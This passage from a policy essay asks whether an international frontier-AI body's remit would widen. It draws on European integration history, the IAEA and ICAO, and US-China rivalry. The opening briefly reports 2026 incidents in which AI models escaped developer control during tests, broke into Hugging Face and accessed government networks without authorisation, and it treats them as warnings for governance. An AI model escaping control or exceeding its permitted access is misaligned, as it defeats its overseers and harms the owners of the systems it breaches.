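These incidents did not cause a catastrophe, but they are the kind of warning that the frontier-AI body would exist to act on, since its remit includes models that escape their developers' control. They also show a gap in the crisis argument, because governments can only respond to a crisis they know about, and Anthropic did not know about one of its own incidents for seven months.

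### Who gained powers afterwards

No international body appears to have gained any authority because of the incidents. The closest candidate is the EU AI Office, but the EU's governments had approved its stronger powers before OpenAI's disclosure.

After the incidents, the EU said its existing rules already gave regulators the tools they needed, Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Legal experts were less sure. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that companies may not have to report future incidents. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and that officials in California thought the incident fell below the state's threshold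 for mandatory reporting.

The United States went further, at least in its formal rules. In August the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, but companies could choose whether to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. In October the administration required AI companies to report and fix security incidents, according to AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026). An Anthropic model's unauthorised access to government networks prompted the rules, which a federal body called the Superintelligence Force would oversee.

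AiSeek is a news aggregator, so its account needs some caution. It also says that the penalties were unclear. On 30 November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. If the American rule exists as AiSeek describes it, it is the clearest new power to come out of the incidents, but it had not yet changed much in practice.

Britain announced plans in October to amend its laws and create a new way of responding to AI incidents (Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). Anthropic agreed to let METR, a private organisation, investigate its four incidents, which gave METR access to evidence but no authority over the company.

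So governments turned first to their own laws and agencies, as they had with coal in 1959 and steel after 1974. This is only a partial test of the crisis argument, because there was no frontier-AI body for governments to strengthen. Five months is also short compared with the seven years the steel crisis took.

If the body had existed, the incidents would mainly have been a reason for build-up, meaning more authority over the same subject. It would have licensed the training of these models, but the incidents happened during tests, so it would have needed authority to set rules for test environments, demand reports of escapes and send its own investigators. Judging by the Anthropic and British cases, those rules might have to cover outside contractors and even government institutes. The body would then supervise more organisations, but its subject would still be the safety of frontier models.

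The companies' reaction counts against part of the obsolescence argument. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a pause so that safety research could catch up. Soares says that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed the idea. Steelmakers took decades to organise at European level, but rival AI executives took about two months to support a common position. But the executives wanted to slow down their own industry, and the hospitals, unions and other groups that might want a wider remit have no reason to organise any faster than before.

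### Ways to update a remit

A treaty can allow for change in several ways, and they differ in how easily they let a body's scope grow.

*Amendment* is the slowest, because every member normally has to agree. Schmitter observes that this makes the provisions of European treaties almost impossible to change. The provisions pile up and contradict each other, and governments work around them through informal deals. For the frontier-AI body, a strict amendment rule would protect members from unwanted widening of its remit, but it could leave them with an outdated threshold.

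*Delegated rules* let members or officials change technical details without a new treaty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a good model. Its members can speed up cuts in chemicals the treaty already covers. If they can't reach consensus, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the decision binds even the countries that voted against it. But adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

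In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol amended it to cover hydrofluorocarbons, which industry had adopted to replace gases that damage the ozone layer. Hydrofluorocarbons do very little harm to the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. The amendment took effect in January 2019, 26 months after governments adopted it. It widened the treaty's remit, but this wasn't functional spillover, because countries could have protected the ozone layer without it.

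The European Commission can already use delegated rules to change the compute threshold at which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose a systemic risk under the EU's AI Act, unless Parliament or the Council objects. A frontier-AI body could have a similar power over its own threshold. That would help keep its rules up to date with the technology without giving it a new subject to regulate, although a much lower threshold would bring many more developers under its authority.

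An *expiry clause* ends a treaty or a power on a fixed date unless members renew it. Governments may accept a strong power more readily if they know it will lapse, which is how Alter and Steinberg explain part of the 1981 decision. The useful period for AI would be much shorter than the ECSC's fifty years. Scher and colleagues propose 30 days for emergency changes to their treaty, and a year or two might suit a new power of inspection.

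A drawback of expiry is that a member that dislikes a power can end it by refusing to renew it. Expiry also doesn't guarantee that an arrangement stays temporary. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial period of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The ECSC's members let their treaty lapse on schedule, but they moved coal and steel under the general rules of the European Community, so common authority over both industries continued.

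A *review clause* only requires members to look at the rules again by a certain date, so they can reconsider a remit without waiting for a disaster. On Schmitter's theory, members who are content will usually leave things alone, so most reviews should change little. But a review can become an opportunity for unrelated demands, like the ban on "nudification" apps in the AI Act.

Governments could combine these methods to keep the frontier-AI body narrow but useful. Officials could change the threshold within weeks, new inspection powers could lapse after a year or two, and any new subject would need ratification by every member. The body could then adapt quickly within its remit, though widening the remit would be very slow. If ratification took 26 months, as it did for the hydrofluorocarbon amendment, the length of task that AI can complete would double four to six times, at METR's two rates,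 before the body could act on the new subject.

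## Six allied democracies and a body that must include rivals

A body's remit widens to cover a problem in another field only if governments allow it. In the 1960s Haas and Schmitter applied neofunctionalism to Latin America, where governments had just signed trade agreements. Integration there soon stalled, so neofunctionalists had to ask what had made Western Europe different.

### What the six had in common

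Schmitter lists conditions that the early theorists had taken for granted. All the members were democracies, and their citizens could organise freely at home and with allies abroad. The gains from integration reached many groups and shifted over time. Members differed in size, wealth and products, but these differences divided them in different ways, so the same countries were not on the same side of every dispute. Another organisation handled the region's external security.

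Haas also stressed industrial economies and strong interest groups and parties. The table applies these conditions to two versions of the frontier-AI body.

| Condition | The ECSC's six members | A body with the United States and China | A body of the United States and its allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic governments | Yes | No, because China is a one-party state | Mostly |
| Groups free to organise across borders | Yes | Not in China | Yes |
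| Similar economies and widely spread gains | Largely | Both are industrial, but the two have most of the frontier developers | All are industrial, but most frontier developers are American |
| External security handled elsewhere | Yes, by NATO and American forces | No, because each is the other's main military rival | Yes, though the main protector would also be a member |

Political spillover would work badly in a body that included both the United States and China. American hospitals or software companies could press Washington to extend the body's remit, but they would have no independent Chinese associations to work with. Beijing could also block the extension even if Washington agreed.

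Security is probably a bigger obstacle. Schmitter points out that EU members trust one another not to use force, so they worry less about which of them gains more. The United States and China don't have that trust. If a new rule on chips or research hurt both countries but hurt China less, American officials might reject it for that reason alone. According to *Transformations in World Politics* (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005), Haas expected voluntary cooperation mainly where concerns about people's welfare outweighed concerns about national power, but the American and Chinese governments both treat frontier AI as a source of national power.

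But the six had not always been allies. Germany had invaded four of the other five within the previous twelve years. Börzel and Risse argue in *Grand Theories of Integration and the Challenges of Comparative Regionalism* (2019) that the ECSC was mainly a way to contain West Germany and protect its neighbours. So mistrust can be a reason to create a common body.

The French could take that risk because West Germany had no army in 1951 and American troops were stationed there. If the ECSC had failed, France would still have had American protection. No outside power could reassure the United States and China in the same way.

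Most voters also supported European integration at first or paid it little attention, which left officials and business groups free to work out the details. Ruggie and colleagues think this became much harder once politicians found that they could win or lose votes over Europe. AI is already a matter of public argument, so the officials of a frontier-AI body would have less room to widen its remit unnoticed.

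### What Haas concluded about world organisations

In *International Integration* (1961), Haas asked whether the methods developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels would work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations in New York. The answer depended partly on how governments settled disagreements. They could accept only what the most reluctant member would allow, split the difference, or redefine the problem so that everyone gained from doing more together. Haas called the third method upgrading the common interest.

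Upgrading is the most likely of the three to widen a remit. Haas thought upgrading was more likely if governments had given some authority to an institution whose task was expansive by nature. The ECSC's task of building a common market fits that description fairly well, but licensing training runs does not.

Haas concluded that integration in other regions would "obey impulses peculiar to them" rather than follow a universal law based on Europe. Widening could still happen elsewhere, but we can't tell from the European record alone whether to expect it.

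Haas then tested the theory on a world body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). The ILO dates from 1919 and writes international labour standards. It should have been a promising case, because employers and trade unions vote in it alongside governments, which gives them a more formal role than interest groups had in the ECSC.

In their introduction to a reissue of *Beyond the nation state*, Ruggie and three co-authors (2008) explain that Haas chose the ILO for its long history and because workers' rights were closely tied to European integration. Haas coded more than forty years of its conventions and found few of the effects the theory predicted. The ILO had built a substantial body of labour law and helped create a network of outside organisations, but it could not rise above the politics of its member governments.

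The main reason was that governments, employers and unions had no common set of interests or ideas. The ILO's leaders therefore had little room to propose anything ambitious, and members agreed mostly on neutral technical services. A later dispute supports this explanation. In 1977 the United States left the ILO for more than two years, partly because it did not accept that the employer and worker delegates from communist states were independent of their governments.

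A frontier-AI body could face the same objection if it gave seats to companies and unions. American delegates might ask whether a Chinese developer was speaking for itself, and Chinese delegates might ask the same about an American developer with large defence contracts.

### Regions that trade heavily but share little authority

If economic dependence were enough to produce strong common institutions, the regions that trade most internally should have them. Börzel and Risse checked this by comparing the share of each region's trade that stays inside the region with the authority its organisations held in 2010. The authority scores come from a dataset by the political scientists Liesbet Hooghe, Gary Marks and others, and measure how far states decide by majority vote and how much they delegate to common officials and courts.

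Only Europe combined very high trade with strong institutions. North America and East Asia came next in trade, but their institutions were weak. China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend heavily on one another's factories but have almost no formal organisation of their own to manage this. Several African and Latin American organisations have much more authority, although their members trade relatively little with each other.

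Börzel and Risse think that East Asia lacks a shared identity among its political leaders because China, Japan and South Korea have never settled their disputes over past wrongs. They admit that the evidence on identity is still sketchy, and it is hard to tell whether a shared identity produces common institutions or results from them. Their comparison also measures authority, not whether any remit widened. Still, it counts against the expectation that dependence alone will produce strong common institutions, since East Asia makes most of the world's advanced chips and has some of the weakest common institutions.

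North America is even more relevant to a body limited to allies. Canada, Mexico and the United States hold competitive elections, let interest groups organize freely and trade a great deal with each other, yet their trade agreement has no strong common institutions. The United States and the EU also shelved their plans for a transatlantic trade partnership. American governments have usually been able to get what they want from smaller partners without giving authority to a common body, and they might expect the same in AI.

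### How the IAEA's work grew

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer match than the ECSC in one respect, because the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it from its founding in 1957, and China joined in 1984. The Agency's original job was to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to check, through inspections known as *safeguards*, that countries did not divert civilian material to weapons.

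The IAEA's safeguards became much stronger. The 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty obliged members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, governments agreed on a protocol that gives the IAEA more information and wider access in countries that adopt it. These changes were build-up, because the IAEA gained more authority over the same subject. But the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty have to accept inspections only at sites they choose, so the rivals mostly gave the IAEA authority over other countries.

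The Agency's Statute had also let it write safety standards from the beginning, so the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 gave governments a reason to do more within the existing remit. According to the IAEA, experts from 62 countries drafted two conventions by mid-August, and member states adopted both on 26 September. One requires countries to give early warning of accidents that could affect their neighbours. Flakus and Johnson, two Agency officials, explain that it applies even if a release of radioactive material is only likely. The other, the IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident*, organises emergency help but lets each country decide whether to send any and on what terms.

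Governments later added conventions on the safety of nuclear power stations and radioactive waste. Under the text reproduced in *Nuclear Safety* (2019), responsibility for safety remains with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation. Members report to one another and answer questions about their reports. They strengthened this peer review after the 2011 accident at Fukushima, according to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*. Neither the Agency nor the other members can order a state to close an unsafe reactor.

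Rivals can act quickly after a disaster. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments on both sides of the Cold War had adopted two conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on emergency assistance. Five months after the AI break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, governments had nothing comparable, although the break-in did far less harm. Even Chernobyl did not persuade governments to let foreign officials regulate their reactors.

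Nuclear security, the protection of material and sites from theft and sabotage, is a clearer case of widening. The term does not appear in the 1957 Statute, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2019), a non-profit organisation, says the IAEA's role grew from "practically zero". IAEA members adopted a convention on protecting nuclear material in 1979, and the Agency started a security programme in 1997 after reports of smuggling. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it created an office for nuclear security and a fund to pay for the work.

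Functional spillover explains this fairly well. Safeguards are supposed to keep civilian material out of weapons, and they can't do so if terrorists steal it. Findlay writes in *The IAEA's Critical Role in Nuclear Security* that member states at first disagreed about whether security fell within the Agency's mandate, but all of them now accept that it does.

They accept it in a weak form, though. The Agency advises and trains governments, and sends experts when a country invites them. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2019 that members still disagreed about how large the role should be. Opponents of a larger role resisted giving the programme a substantially larger share of the regular budget, so it relied heavily on voluntary contributions. A government that dislikes the wider remit can tolerate it more easily when others pay for it. The arrangement still excludes military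 material, which makes up most of the world's weapons-usable stock.

The IAEA's record is therefore evidence that rivals will sometimes widen a common body's remit. It also suggests that they will do so most readily when the new work is advice they can refuse.

### How aviation rules spread to security and emissions

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has a similar history. Governments created it under a 1944 treaty, mainly to agree on navigation and other technical rules for international flights. A wave of hijackings led its members to adopt security standards in 1974. After September 2001 they also accepted regular audits of airport security, which gave ICAO more authority as well as more work.

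Aviation security does better on the four questions than most of the ECSC's linkages did. Governments cared about safe flights, and poor screening at one airport endangered every country it had flights to. After repeated attacks, governments found that danger compelling. ICAO was the obvious place to set common standards because it already worked with the same aviation authorities.

ICAO's original task did not, however, require rules on noise or emissions, because aircraft can navigate safely without them. ICAO set standards for aircraft noise in 1971 and for engine pollution in 1981. In 1997 the Kyoto Protocol directed industrial countries to deal with emissions from international aviation through ICAO. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions in 2012, Washington and Beijing objected, and many governments preferred a global scheme to a European one. In 2016 ICAO's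 members agreed on a scheme to offset growth in carbon dioxide from international flights.

ICAO still has limited power to enforce its rules. A country can depart from a standard by notifying ICAO, and ICAO cannot fine an airline. The 1944 treaty does not cover military aircraft, and the carbon scheme does not cover domestic flights. China stayed out of the scheme's voluntary phase, which ends in 2026. China's case shows that a rival can also respond to widening by remaining a member but declining the new task for as long as the rules allow.

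### How often narrow remits widen

The IAEA and ICAO are two of the best-known technical agencies, so they may make such agencies look more successful than they usually are. Hooghe, Tobias Lenz and Marks followed 76 international organisations from 1950 to 2010 in *A Theory of International Organization* (2019). They distinguish *task-specific* organisations, which deal with a particular problem for whichever states share it, from *general-purpose* organisations, which handle many subjects for states that feel they belong together.

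General-purpose organisations tended to add subjects over time, while task-specific ones mostly stayed near their original field. Hooghe and colleagues trace the difference to the founding agreement. States that trust each other can sign an open-ended treaty and leave later governments to work out the details, but those with little sense of community want to know exactly what they are agreeing to, so their treaty leaves less room for new tasks.

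The frontier-AI body would be task-specific, and if it included the United States and China, its members would have very little sense of community. Both features suggest that its remit would stay stable. The comparison is weakened, however, because the EU counts as a general-purpose organisation even though it began with coal and steel. If researchers classify an organisation by what it became, its category can't fully explain why it grew. The ECSC's preamble and Schuman's declaration did at least set out wider ambitions from the start, which OpenAI's proposal for an AI agency did not.

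### Could a shared danger override mistrust?

Supporters of an AI body can answer that neofunctionalists studied the wrong kind of problem. Cooperation on coal and steel was about prosperity, and governments can tolerate a badly designed market. An AI model that escapes its developers' control or helps to spread a virus could kill people in both America and China. If each country's safety depends on what happens in the other's data centres, they may have to cooperate, however little they trust each other.

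Börzel and Risse give this some support, finding that common security problems have often done more than trade to create regional organisations. Southeast Asian governments founded ASEAN partly to keep the peace while they disputed borders, and African governments revived several organisations in the 1990s to deal with civil wars that spread across borders. East Asia is the exception, since the nuclear threat from North Korea and the disputes in the South China Sea have not produced strong common institutions.

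Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of dangerous nuclear activities, which the Soviet Union rejected. Boudreaux and colleagues, in one of these works, argue that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. They also argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

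China could see a cap on training compute as another Baruch Plan. The United States has received most of the world's AI chips, so a cap might leave American developers with the best models while China was still catching up. If the Chinese government expected to overtake them, it would have even more reason to wait before agreeing to a cap.

Sharing safety methods can also require trust. Hatz describes a study by Ding, which found that when the United States cooperated with Russia and China on nuclear safety, simple measures were easier to share than complex ones. Engineers who explain a complex safeguard may have to reveal how the system behind it works. AI inspectors would face this problem whenever they examined a model's training in detail.

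Even if the shared-danger argument is right, it mainly explains why rivals would create an AI body. They would widen its remit only if they also believed that controlling frontier models was not enough. A leaked model that helped people make viruses might convince them that DNA companies needed rules. But the nuclear powers responded to their shared danger with inspections that applied mostly to other countries, and the United States and China could do the same with AI.

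### What Washington and Beijing did in 2026

American policy in 2026 gave little sign that a shared danger had overcome mistrust. In February the UN General Assembly approved the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel can't bind any government, so Washington was objecting to even a mild UN role in AI. The same month Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

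China has been much more welcoming in public. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, and it has emphasised help for developing countries. Such a body would be closer to an agency that spreads access to AI than to one that licenses training, and a government can support it while still refusing to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The two governments' actions also point to rivalry. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and built Pax Silica without it. China has backed Huawei's separate supply chain, which would make Chinese developers less dependent on chips that an American-led body could track.

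The incidents of 2026 changed American domestic policy more than foreign policy. But the reported move from voluntary tests to compulsory incident reporting suggests that a government can tighten its rules within months when its own networks are at risk, so the hostility the United States showed to international rules in February may not last.

The two countries have reached one narrow agreement before. In November 2024 presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a useful promise about a shared danger, but it needed no inspectors, budget or common agency. Governments that can reassure each other with a statement have less reason to create an international body, and less reason still to widen its remit.

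The answer to the third of the four questions, whether governments find the case for action compelling, is therefore no for joint supervision at the end of 2026. A much worse incident could change that, but only if it convinced both governments that the technology endangered them more than the other country's lead did.

### One body or several

The nuclear field suggests that when rivals agree to act on a new subject, they often prefer a separate arrangement to widening an existing body's remit. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls outside the IAEA. When governments banned nuclear tests in a 1996 treaty, they planned a new organisation in Vienna to detect explosions, although the IAEA already had inspectors based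 there.

Membership is part of the reason. Exporters could agree on controls more easily without the countries that wanted to buy from them. AI would raise the same problem, since chip exporters might want common rules that China would never accept, while rules for DNA companies would need to include countries that have no frontier developers. With separate bodies, each subject can have its own members, and one body can fail without ending the others.

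But separate arrangements may not last. Between 2010 and 2016 world leaders held four Nuclear Security Summits, which won public promises and kept the subject in the news. Holgate writes that nuclear security has since been "in a phase of regression", partly because new risks have drawn attention away and partly because the earlier work succeeded (*Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials*, 2025). The IAEA's security office outlasted the summits. Governments may therefore give an existing body a new task when the work needs permanent staff and experts the body already has, as ICAO's airport audits did.

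The frontier-AI body might gain some advisory work in this way, such as training national officials to test models or helping electricity companies prepare for attacks by AI. Binding rules on DNA companies or software makers would affect more sensitive interests and need different members, so spill-around is more likely.

### Starting with allies

A government that wants a stronger body could leave China out at first. The allies would meet most of the conditions that helped the ECSC, and they could probably agree on new subjects more easily. But the body might still be weak, as North America's institutions are, because the United States would be by far the largest member and would need the others less than they needed it.

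The body would also have a serious gap in its original task, because it could license every training run in the United States, Europe and Japan and still miss a dangerous model in China. It would need to add a member more urgently than it would need to widen its remit. Ruggie and colleagues acknowledge that neofunctionalism does nothing to explain how organisations take in new members.

Adding subjects to the remit could also conflict with adding members. China would have to accept every subject the allies had added before it could join. If the allies hoped to bring China in later, they would have a good reason to keep the remit narrow.
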